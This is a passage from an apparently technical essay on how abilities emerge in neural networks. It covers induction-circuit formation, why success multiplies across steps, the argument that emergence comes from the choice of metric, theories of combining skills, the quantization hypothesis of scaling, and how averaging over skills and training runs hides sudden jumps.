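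The removal result also follows, because a product is zero when one of its factors is zero. The 17 percent that survived in real models could come from weaker heads that do some of the same job. If the removed head supplied 83 percent of one factor and the weaker heads supplied the rest, the product would fall to 17 percent of its original value.

Both accounts also describe growth that is very slow at first and then speeds up. Dong explains the minimum drive with a smooth growth equation. While a circuit's completeness φ is small, it grows in proportion to φ^(2−1/*K*), and competing skills shrink it in proportion to φ. In the product model, completeness grows in proportion to φ^(2−2/*K*). The two differ mainly in that only Dong's equation includes a term that shrinks completeness.

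Suppose a circuit has three equal parts of quality *a*, and each loses a tenth of its value per unit of time because other skills compete for the same heads. Training improves each part at a rate of about *a*², while competition reduces it at a rate of 0.1*a*, so the parts grow only if *a* is above 0.1. Parts that start at 0.2 therefore grow, while parts that start at 0.01 shrink unless a random fluctuation lifts them above 0.1. Without the competition, the parts that start at 0.01 would need no such fluctuation and would reach the drop after 99 units of time.

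Dong found some evidence of this pushback. Dong took Pythia models with 70 million weights that had not yet formed induction and continued training them on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages. None of 12 runs formed induction when repeated passages made up 26 percent of the mix or less, but 4 of 5 did at 28 percent. In an artificial task, a finished circuit's accuracy fell to chance within 200 steps once the examples that supported it were gone. However, the Pythia runs processed far less text per step than normal training, which does form induction heads on ordinary text. The 26 percent figure is therefore specific to this experiment, and Dong found that larger models need a smaller share of repeated passages.

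### What the spread of waiting times could decide

If a circuit forms as a rare event with a constant probability per step, runs that differ only in their random seed should form it at widely varying times. With an average wait of 5,000 steps, about 18 percent of runs would succeed in the first 1,000 steps, and about 14 percent would still be waiting after 10,000. If the parts compound from nearly equal starts, the runs should finish close together. For example, three parts that start at 0.010 take 99 units of time, and three that start at 0.009 take 110.

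Dong measured the spread in finishing times with 60 seeds at each of several difficulty levels. At the easiest level, the runs finished at nearly the same time, with a standard deviation of 7 percent of the mean. At the two hardest levels, the spread was close to the memoryless pattern. The hard runs used the adding task with the shortcut, so they show how the waiting time behaves but not how many parts the network was assembling.

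A wide spread in waiting times doesn't prove that circuits form by chance either, because each seed also changes the network's starting weights, and very uneven starting values could spread out the product model's waiting times too. Dong reports an earlier comparison that avoids this problem. When training used all the data at every step, the waiting times were tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of roughly 11 percent of the mean. When training used small random batches, they became memoryless. Both versions began from random starting weights, so batch noise is the more likely cause of the spread.

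Barak and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their parity experiments, where runs with the same starting weights but different examples finished at similar times. Dong argues that both findings can be right. Large batches reveal the weak, steady signal towards the right bits, and progress on the parts compounds. With small batches, noise hides the signal and progress depends on lucky fluctuations. If so, how much the examples affect the finishing time may depend on the batch size as well as the task.

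A more direct test would be to copy a network partway through its plateau and continue training the copies on different data. In the product model, a circuit with a 99-unit wait that has trained for 50 units has 49 left, so all the copies should finish at about the same time. If the chance of the circuit forming doesn't depend on how long the network has already trained, the copies should finish at widely different times, and their average remaining wait should be as long as it was at the start of training.

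The evidence from language models can't replace this test. *PolyPythias*, which supplied nine of the ten runs at each size for the Pythia experiment, used a different seed for each run, and a new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) repeated six training set-ups with three seeds each, which is enough to check an average but too few to show the shape of a distribution.

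One experiment favours compounding. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads formed in a short period. Influential examples from much earlier or later worked about as well as those from around the time of the jump when swapped in for them. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95 percent of the examples in a 100-step window during the jump. If formation depended on many random attempts, hiding most of the data should usually delay it. This evidence is indirect, because the heads may already have passed the stage that depended on luck by the start of that window.

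### Why real circuits seem to form in stages

The strongest clue about real models comes from Pythia, where each extra part multiplies a circuit's formation time by only about 1.26, as mentioned earlier. Dong gets this figure by comparing when a circuit appears with when its earliest part appears. Induction takes about 1.24 times as long as the previous-token head, so if that head forms at step 1,000, induction forms at about step 1,240. Indirect object identification, which Dong counts as a four-part circuit, takes about 2.1 times as long as its earliest part.

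Neither account predicts such a short delay if all the parts start from nothing at the same time. In the product model, going from two parts to three multiplies the wait by about 4 if the parts start at 0.1, and by more than 20 if they start at 0.01. A blind search would be even slower. Both accounts allow a short delay if most parts are already good when the last ones begin to improve. This fits Dong's view that the early stages take little training.

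The previous-token head is likely an example of a stage that is easy to learn. The last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone, so a head that copies information about the previous token to the current position can lower the loss before any induction head exists. Dong built an artificial task with several levels, and small transformers learned the levels in order of depth for all six random seeds.

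The training data seem to determine which part develops first. In the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues, attending from a label to the preceding item is useless until matching works, so the previous-token step starts to improve last. In real text, the previous-token step has other uses and can come first. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found that previous-token heads and other kinds of head reached their milestones in a different order in each of its three models.

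The figure of 1.26 is only a rough guide. Other methods that Dong cites give between about 1.6 and 2.7 per part, and a ratio of arrival times makes the delay from the last step look small whenever the earliest part is slow to form. Dong also tested a harder skill, whether Pythia models could work out a labelling rule from examples in the text. The 70-million-weight model did not learn this in 143,000 steps. The 160-million-weight model took about 12,400 steps, and the 410-million-weight model about 3,900. The skill appeared about five times as late as induction, and at 1.26 per part a fivefold delay would mean about seven additional parts. Either this skill needs many more parts than induction does, or some of its steps multiply the arrival time by far more than 1.26.

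## How gradual gains in separate skills become a steep rise on a combined task

An unfinished part of a circuit can slow the learning of the other parts, but separate skills often don't depend on each other in this way. Training on ordinary text can improve a model's arithmetic and its knowledge of a programming language at the same time, because each skill lowers the loss on different tokens. A task that needs both skills may still go from near-total failure to reliable success while each skill improves at a steady pace, because the chances of success at each skill multiply.

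### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose an AI agent has to complete 50 steps without a mistake, and each step has the same chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of completing all 50 is the chance of success on one step raised to the 50th power.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance that all 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
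| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 90 to 99 percent looks like modest progress, but on a task that needs 50 correct steps, it raises the success rate from about 1 in 200 attempts to 3 in 5. If each improvement cuts the error rate by the same proportion, the success rate rises most steeply when the agent makes about one mistake per attempt, which here means 98 percent accuracy per step.

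Longer tasks delay the rise without sharpening it much. To go from 10 to 90 percent success on a ten-step task, the agent has to cut its error rate per step from about 21 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 20. On a 50-step task, it has to cut that rate from about 4.5 percent to 0.2 percent, a factor of 21. Multiplying success rates across steps therefore produces a jump only if the error rate per step is also falling quickly.

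Real mistakes are seldom independent, and this changes the result a great deal. An agent that fails every step in a tenth of its tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest would get 90 percent of steps right, like the agent in the first row, but it would finish 90 percent of its tasks instead of 0.5 percent. Agents can also repair mistakes. An agent that gets 98 percent of steps right has a 36 percent chance of completing 50 steps, and if it catches and fixes half of its errors, the chance rises to 61 percent. The table therefore underestimates success for agents whose mistakes cluster or can be undone, but overestimates it if joining the steps together is itself difficult.

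### The argument that emergence comes from the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

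One explanation starts from a loss per token that falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right is *e*^(−loss), and if tokens are independent, the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is that number raised to the power *L*. This example uses invented losses and a five-token answer.

| Loss per token | Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
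|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

If each row is a larger model, the third column looks like an ability that appears suddenly, while the last column shows steady improvement from the start. The size of the test also matters, because the model in the first row would get only about one question in 3,000 fully right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

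Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

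Most other models with claimed emergent abilities were closed to outsiders, so for these Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Two of its 39 preferred metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed cases. One is exact string match, which gives no credit for a partly right answer. The other, multiple choice grade, gives a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option, so on a two-option question, a model that raises that probability from 49 to 51 percent goes from zero to full marks. The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench scores use these two metrics, since common metrics would account for many of the claims anyway. A direct comparison on Google's LaMDA models is stronger evidence. They showed jumps on some tasks under multiple choice grade, but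 the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models by choosing strict enough metrics. The researchers knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities in these models.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." In the formula, accuracy on the whole task is the product of the accuracies on its parts, so anyone who knows those can predict the rise. The rise is still real for the user. Someone who needs the sum of two four-digit numbers has little use for an answer with one wrong digit, so exact match is the natural measure for that person.

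The argument also holds only if the separate skills were improving all along. On parity, even a more forgiving metric would show no progress until the model reads every bit. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and some jumps still appear under continuous metrics.

A smooth loss curve is not enough to predict a jump. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* traced the company's models on a single measure of loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and OpenAI stresses that no one could have known beforehand that they would appear at that level. The loss is an average over all tokens. To forecast performance on one task from it, a researcher would also need to know which tokens the task depends on,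 how well the model handles them and how many must be right together.

### Skills that arrive at their own pace

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) tracked how separate skills combine during training. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. Each picture showed one object, which was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They trained the model on some of the eight combinations and tested whether it could generate the others. Three small classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were correct, and the score was the product of the three probabilities.

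The model first learned to draw the combinations most similar to its training pictures. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could draw combinations that differed from the closest training picture in one property. It learned to draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two, at about the 40th pass, and the score for that combination rose suddenly. When the researchers added the probabilities of getting the size, color and shape right instead of multiplying them, progress on the same pictures looked smooth.

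The sudden rise also happened partly because the model learned one skill late. It got shape and size roughly right early on but was slow to learn to change the colour, and the product could not rise until it did. Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning in a test on photographs of faces, although the pattern only partly held.

They summarize the idea in a toy model. Each of *n* skills has a probability *p* of being learned at each step, and the model never forgets a skill. After *t* steps, the chance that it has learned a particular skill is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ, so the chance that it has learned all of them is

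(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01, a single skill reaches even odds after about 69 steps. A task that needs four skills takes about 183 steps, and one that needs ten takes about 269. Once there are several skills, doubling their number adds just under 70 steps.

This delay is much shorter than the plateaus that occur when parts multiply each other during training. In the product model with parts that start at 0.01, going from one part to four lengthened the wait by a factor of about 7,000. Going from one skill to four in the toy model lengthens it by a factor of 2.7, because each skill learns at full speed whatever state the others are in, and the time to learn the combined task depends only on the slowest skill.

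Needing more skills makes the curve start flat but doesn't shorten the climb. In the toy model, going from a 10 to a 90 percent chance of success takes about 220 steps for one skill and about 300 for ten. Okawa and colleagues describe the curves as much sharper when the task needs more skills, which is true of their shape but not of how long the climb takes. The toy model also treats the skills as independent. If several depend on the same underlying ability, they will tend to arrive together, and the combined task will be learned sooner than the formula predicts.

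Okawa and colleagues expect an "explosion of capabilities" because the number of possible tasks grows much faster than the number of skills. Ten skills give 210 different sets of four, and twenty give 4,845. A model that learns skills at a constant rate could therefore gain combined abilities at an increasing rate, provided that it can combine any of the skills it has.

### Combinations of skills as models grow

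Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain why larger models can use so many combinations of skills. The training text can't contain them all, because 10,000 basic skills form about 400 trillion sets of four.

Their argument relies on *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to experiments that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text. For one well-known family of models, called Chinchilla, the loss is

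1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. Arora and Goyal call the rest *excess entropy*, and they link it to the model's misunderstandings. In a sentence about councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a reader knows who "they" are. A model that is split evenly between the two groups pays a loss of log 2 on a question about it, and all of that loss is avoidable.

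Separating the avoidable excess from the rest of the loss explains how a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. For a model with 10 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, increasing both numbers tenfold lowers the loss, by the formula, from 2.11 to 1.86. That is a drop of only 12 percent, but the excess falls by about half, from 0.50 to 0.25.

Halving the error rate per step keeps the chance of success about the same on a task with twice as many steps. If a tenfold scale-up halves the error rate, a model that could reliably combine four skills could combine about eight after one scale-up and sixteen after two. Arora and Goyal prove a version of this for their theoretical model, in which competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

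That result depends on several assumptions:

- Some unknown process creates each piece of text by drawing a random set of skills, and understanding the text requires all of them.
- Multiple-choice questions about the text can measure understanding, and the model's loss on them stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess entropy.
- The scaling laws continue to hold as the models grow.

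The theory depends heavily on the assumption about random sets of skills. If ordinary text mixes skills at random, then a model that misunderstands few pieces of text must be combining skills well. The theory doesn't explain how training achieves this, because it takes the falling loss as given. It also gives little reason for confidence about tasks that combine skills in ways unlike ordinary text, and Arora and Goyal note that the tasks current models fail tend to be of that kind.

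Arora and Goyal's theory predicts a gradual rise, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". If the error rate on each step halved with every tenfold scale-up, a 50-step task would need more than four such scale-ups to go from 10 to 90 percent success. A faster rise requires errors on that task to fall much faster than the average error over all text.

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, reach the opposite conclusion, although they describe skills and texts in a similar way. They assume that a model can combine two skills directly once they have appeared together in enough of its training texts. They also assume that if it can combine A with B, and B with C, it can combine A with C. Whether it can do a task then depends on whether chains of these pairs connect all the skills the task needs.

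A random network changes abruptly as links are added. With fewer than one link per skill on average, the skills form many small, separate clusters. Above that level, a single large cluster forms. It contains about 58 percent of the skills at an average of 1.5 links, 80 percent at 2 and 94 percent at 3. On this basis, Nayak and Varshney argue that the ability to combine skills can itself appear at a threshold, though they accept that a metric can exaggerate a jump. Their result depends on the chaining rule, which lets a single well-placed link connect many pairs of skills.

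### Knowing the parts without having the whole

Both theories leave open whether a model that has the parts can use them together, but experiments can test this. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) gave models documents about fictional people or companies and asked them to work out a hidden piece of text. For example, the text might be a relative's name followed by that relative's birth year, with the two facts in different places. Each task took two to four reasoning steps. Steele and Katz also measured how many of the relevant facts each model found.

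| Model | Relevant facts found | Combined tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, 8 billion weights | 92% | 80% |
| Mixtral, 47 billion weights | 89% | 53% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 82% | 20% |

If a task needed two to four facts and finding them were the only difficulty, the product rule would predict 73 to 85 percent for LLaMA-3, which fits its score. It would predict at least 64 percent for Mixtral and at least 45 percent for LLaMA-2, but both scored lower. Apparently, these two models also partly lacked the skill of combining facts. The same shortfall appeared in the chains of word problems described earlier. The evidence from Steele and Katz is thin, since each score for combined tasks comes from only 15 trials, and the models are several generations old.

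Training data can also tie skills together wrongly. In one experiment by Okawa and colleagues, one of the three input codes describing the picture was on only for small triangles. The model then drew triangles whenever that code was on, even when asked for a circle. Further training on some of the missing combinations didn't fix the problem, and new examples sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned.

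Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, distinguishes two reasons for such failures. Either the training facts determine the answer and the network is still learning it, or they don't determine the answer and more training on them can't help. Rydel trained linear networks of the kind in the product model, with one to three layers, on invented facts of the form "B is in relation *r* to A". The networks represented each item as a point in space and each relation as a movement from one point to another.

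A network might learn, for each shop in one district, which shop is next door to the east and which is next door to the north. In another district, it might learn only which shops are diagonal from each other. It could recall every fact and still be unable to work out that one move east and one move north make a diagonal, because no fact connects the diagonal with the other two moves.

Rydel built worlds with gaps of this kind. The two- and three-layer networks remembered all their training facts but correctly answered only about 3 percent of the withheld questions about combinations. Rydel then added one fact that closed the gap, and after 2,000 more passes through the facts, these networks answered all the withheld questions correctly. Copies that continued training without the new fact stayed at about 3 percent. Single-layer networks reached 77 percent with the new fact and 11 percent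 without it.

Another experiment used two separate structures, like two maps without a common reference point. Suppose towns A, B and C lie at 0, 3 and 5 km along a road running east. On another map, Q is 2 km east of P and R is 6 km east of P. No one can calculate the distance from C to R until they learn that P is 10 km east of A. That fact fixes all nine distances between the two groups, including the 11 km from C to R. Rydel's experiment withheld 80 comparisons between the structures. The networks answered at most about one of them before the linking fact, and 78 to 80 after it.

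The gain was sudden only when measured by the number of facts, not by training time. The typical three-layer network needed about 2,250 passes through the facts to get 90% of the comparisons right, and the typical single-layer network needed about 24,000. In 468 of 600 runs, the change also caused the network to get at least one of its original facts wrong, and it recovered in all but one of those runs.

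The experiment shows that a model can score very well on every part and still be almost unable to combine them, and that all it lacks may be a small piece of evidence. It also gives some support to Nayak and Varshney's chaining rule, since a single link made many combinations available. But Rydel worked with linear networks and worlds in which relations simply add up. It remains open whether language models have gaps that one fact could close.

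### How reliable current models are

Questions that people find easy can measure the reliability of single steps. Humanity's First Exam, which Google released in November 2026, contains 544 such questions. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, it is meant to test whether a model gets a task and slight variations of it right every time. One example asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

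Google reports that leading models made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release. Being right every time is much harder than being right once. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get five answers in a row right 86 percent of the time and complete 50 steps about 22 percent of the time. Google is also asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. As the test adds these questions, its scores may understate how reliable models are on ordinary steps.

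OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of its staff's work to estimate how often agents complete research tasks unaided, grouped by how long a person would need. These estimates allow a rough test of whether errors multiply on longer tasks. If a four-to-eight-hour task consisted of two independent two-to-four-hour tasks, its success rate would be the square of the shorter tasks' rate.

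| Month in 2026 | Two-to-four-hour tasks | Square of that rate | Four-to-eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

In both months, the agents did better on the longer tasks than multiplication predicts, probably because mistakes cluster on the harder tasks and agents can fix some of them along the way. Still, the longer tasks improved by a larger factor than the shorter ones (2.7 against 2.0), as multiplication predicts. The comparison is only rough, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and the longer tasks may differ in kind as well as length.

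The agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. A project that needed one task of each kind, with no human help and independent errors, would succeed about 7 percent of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 9 percent, whereas raising the success rate on serving code from 25 to 50 percent would double it to 14 percent.

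## Why sudden gains disappear in averages over skills and training runs

A task that combines several skills can go from failure to success quickly even though each skill improves steadily. Conversely, an average over skills can rise smoothly even though the model learns each skill suddenly. If a model learns a hundred equally common skills at a hundred different times, each one raises the average by only one percentage point. Averaging over training runs also hides sudden gains when the runs acquire an ability at different times or at different model sizes.

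### A smooth loss made of many jumps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth loss curves of language models are averages of this kind. According to their *quantization hypothesis*, predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, called *quanta*, and a model either has each one or lacks it. Models learn them in order of usefulness, starting with those that the most tokens depend on. The share of tokens that depend on the *k*-th skill falls as a power of *k*.

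If that share is proportional to 1/*k*², the tenth skill matters for a hundredth as many tokens as the first. Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that a model pays the same extra loss on every token whose skill it lacks. After *n* skills, the avoidable loss is proportional to

1/(*n* + 1)² + 1/(*n* + 2)² + 1/(*n* + 3)² + …

This sum is close to the area under the curve 1/*x*² beyond *n*, which is 1/*n*.

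| Skills learned | Avoidable loss left | Share of that loss removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

The model learns skill 1,001 as suddenly as skill 2, but doing so removes only a thousandth of the remaining avoidable loss, which is too little to see on a graph.

The hypothesis also reproduces the shape of scaling laws. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a model twice as large learns twice as many skills and has half the avoidable loss. If every skill needs the same number of examples, reaching a skill twice as far down the list takes four times as much text, because that skill is a quarter as common. The avoidable loss then falls as one over the square root of the amount of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula.

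How the avoidable loss falls over training steps depends on the pace of learning. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how common the skill is, the square-root law applies again. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption makes sense only for plain gradient descent. If skills are learned one after another at a steady pace, the avoidable loss falls in proportion to one over the number of steps. The loss curve is smooth in both cases.

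Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity subtasks. Each example contained 100 random bits and a marker for one subtask, and the network had to give the parity of the three bits that belonged to that subtask. The *k*-th subtask appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^1.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly. Wider networks and larger training sets solved more of the subtasks, roughly in order of how common they were.

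In a similar experiment with 64 subtasks of two bits each, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall on the median subtask. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved this effect for some two-layer networks that learn to imitate a target with many neurons of unequal strength. The network learns each target neuron abruptly, while the total loss follows a smooth power law.

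Minniti and colleagues also built 32 subtasks that each need two parities, one of their own and one that all 32 share. The answer is 0 only if both parities are 1. A network that knows just one parity is certain of the answer when that parity is 0, which is half the time, and otherwise has to guess. Its loss averages half a bit per answer, compared with about 0.8 bits for a network that knows neither. In the subtask they highlighted, the loss dropped to half a bit, stayed there until the network learned the shared parity, and then dropped again. The curve is a staircase because this task, unlike a single parity, gives partial credit.

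### How well the hypothesis fits language models

The parity networks learned in discrete steps because the researchers built the data that way. To see whether models learn ordinary text similarly, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens, which they call *monogenic*, the loss dropped at one model size and barely changed at the other sizes. On most tokens, which they call *polygenic*, it improved at several sizes. The terms come from genetics, where they describe traits that depend on one gene or on many.

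The polygenic tokens fit the hypothesis if each depends on several skills that models learn at different sizes, but they would look the same if models learned gradually. Michaud and colleagues say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also accept that a sharp drop on a single token might be noise, because they trained only one model at each size.

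They then tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, putting two tokens together if training on them would push the weights in similar directions. Many of the groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence.

If the hypothesis is right, the sizes of these groups should follow the power law implied by the models' loss curve, with an exponent of about −1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That uncertainty is large in practice, because a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its avoidable loss at −1.083, but only about 18 times as many at −1.24. The measurement is compatible with the hypothesis but too imprecise to test it well.

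A smooth total loss is therefore no evidence of whether individual abilities grow gradually or suddenly, because either kind of growth can add up to a smooth curve. This applies to the single loss curve that OpenAI published for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Telling the two cases apart requires splitting the loss up.

### Splitting the loss by example and by weight direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) first tracked the loss on each example separately. This can't distinguish two skills that the same example needs, so they also divided each example's loss among directions in which the weights moved.

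Suppose one training step moves two weights by 0.1 each, and the loss on an example has a slope of −2 along the first weight and +1.5 along the second. The first move lowers the loss by 0.2, the second raises it by 0.15, and the ordinary loss curve shows only a fall of 0.05. Kangaslahti and colleagues did this calculation along combinations of weights instead of single weights, and added a correction for curvature. They chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various points in training, and discarded any along which it didn't fall overall. Adding up the changes along one direction gives a curve for each example, and they grouped examples whose curves had a similar shape and timing.

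Researchers tested this method on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill it needed was carrying, as in 27 + 15, where the units column adds an extra 1 to the tens. When the researchers grouped the output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions, and no group had more than about 51 percent carries. When they also split the loss by direction in weight space, the purest group had 97 percent carries. About 36 percent of the groups from this method showed a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

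Comparing the purest groups somewhat favours the new method, which regroups the examples for every direction and so has more chances to produce a pure group by luck. But a group with 90 percent carries already appeared along the second direction, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The researchers repeated the analysis on a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction changed suddenly, although the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from addition, where the researchers could check each group against the arithmetic, because nobody knows the true list of skills for English. The models were also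 small, and the calculation takes much more compute for larger ones.

These hidden changes are also not always sudden gains in ability. An example's loss is roughly the sum of its curves along all the directions. If that sum falls smoothly, the model's prediction on that example improves smoothly too, even if its curve along one direction drops suddenly. The method therefore gives better evidence of sudden changes inside the network than in what the network can do.

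Other measures can show changes in behaviour that are not visible in the loss. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the average length of the correct words that a small model produced grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-curve, while the training loss stayed smooth. This jump was still visible after averaging over five seeds because it happened at about the same stage of training in all five runs.

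### The order in which skills arrive

The quantization hypothesis treats skills as independent, so only their frequency determines the order in which a network learns them. Minniti and colleagues found that networks usually did learn the more common of 64 separate subtasks first. But they argue that the order also depends on how hard a skill is to learn given the skills a network already has. They tested this with pairs of subtasks in which the answer to one was an ingredient of the other. When the combined subtask appeared 1.1 times as often as its ingredient, the network learned the ingredient first. When it appeared five times as often, the network usually learned the combined subtask first, apparently without using the ingredient's answer.

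In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a common order in which language models trained on ordinary text learn tasks. They tested ten models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or giving a country's capital, and 38 combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which needs both the right ending and capital letters. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80 percent.

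The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and knowledge of the world, and finally harder reasoning and combined tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and was never below 0.64. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place, so some of this agreement comes from tasks that were too hard for most models.

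The result also depends on the definition of "learned". If a task counts as learned when a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation falls to about 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a weak model with a very low best score can reach the required fraction of it without being able to do the task.

In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of its parts, and in 3 before both. A multi-part capability can't work before its parts do, so in these 22 cases the test for a part probably didn't measure the skill the model used in the combined task. The last three cases all involved finding a first letter. The example given for the simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, whereas the combined versions start from a single word, which may be easier.

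Liu and colleagues also estimated the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of other tasks with similar internal representations in the model. The estimates explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. When they estimated from simple tasks alone, the average error rose for every model. Combined tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, which fits the earlier evidence that combining skills is a separate skill.

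The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so the study shows the order in which skills arrived but not how suddenly. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) followed small models more closely and found both sudden and gradual gains. Training went through the same stages in the same order for every seed. The ability to copy facts from earlier in the sequence arrived with a sharp drop in loss, but later skills that seem to build on copying improved together and more gradually. If this is common, the total loss averages over gradual gains as well as jumps.

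### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Averaging over seeds also hides jumps. In counting experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one seed produced a jump and another a nearly straight line. They also trained 200 transformers at each size on addition problems with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that did well.

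As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average over all 200 runs rose much more gradually, as did the share of runs that got at least 20 percent of the test right. The successful runs also became more accurate. The one clear exception was the three-layer threshold described in the opening section.

The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. So the split didn't come from strict scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for most reported jumps.

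Suppose a successful training run scores 90 percent and a failed run scores zero. The chance of success can then rise smoothly while the score in a single series of models jumps from zero to 90 percent.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score | One possible series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 35% | 31.5% | 0% | 90% |
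| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% | 90% |

A lab that trains one model per size sees only something like the last column. Its first success would come at size 2 in about 14 percent of such series, at size 3 in 28 percent, at size 4 in 31 percent and at size 5 in 17 percent. The lab would probably report a threshold at one of these sizes, although the smallest model could already learn the task. In about four in ten series, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

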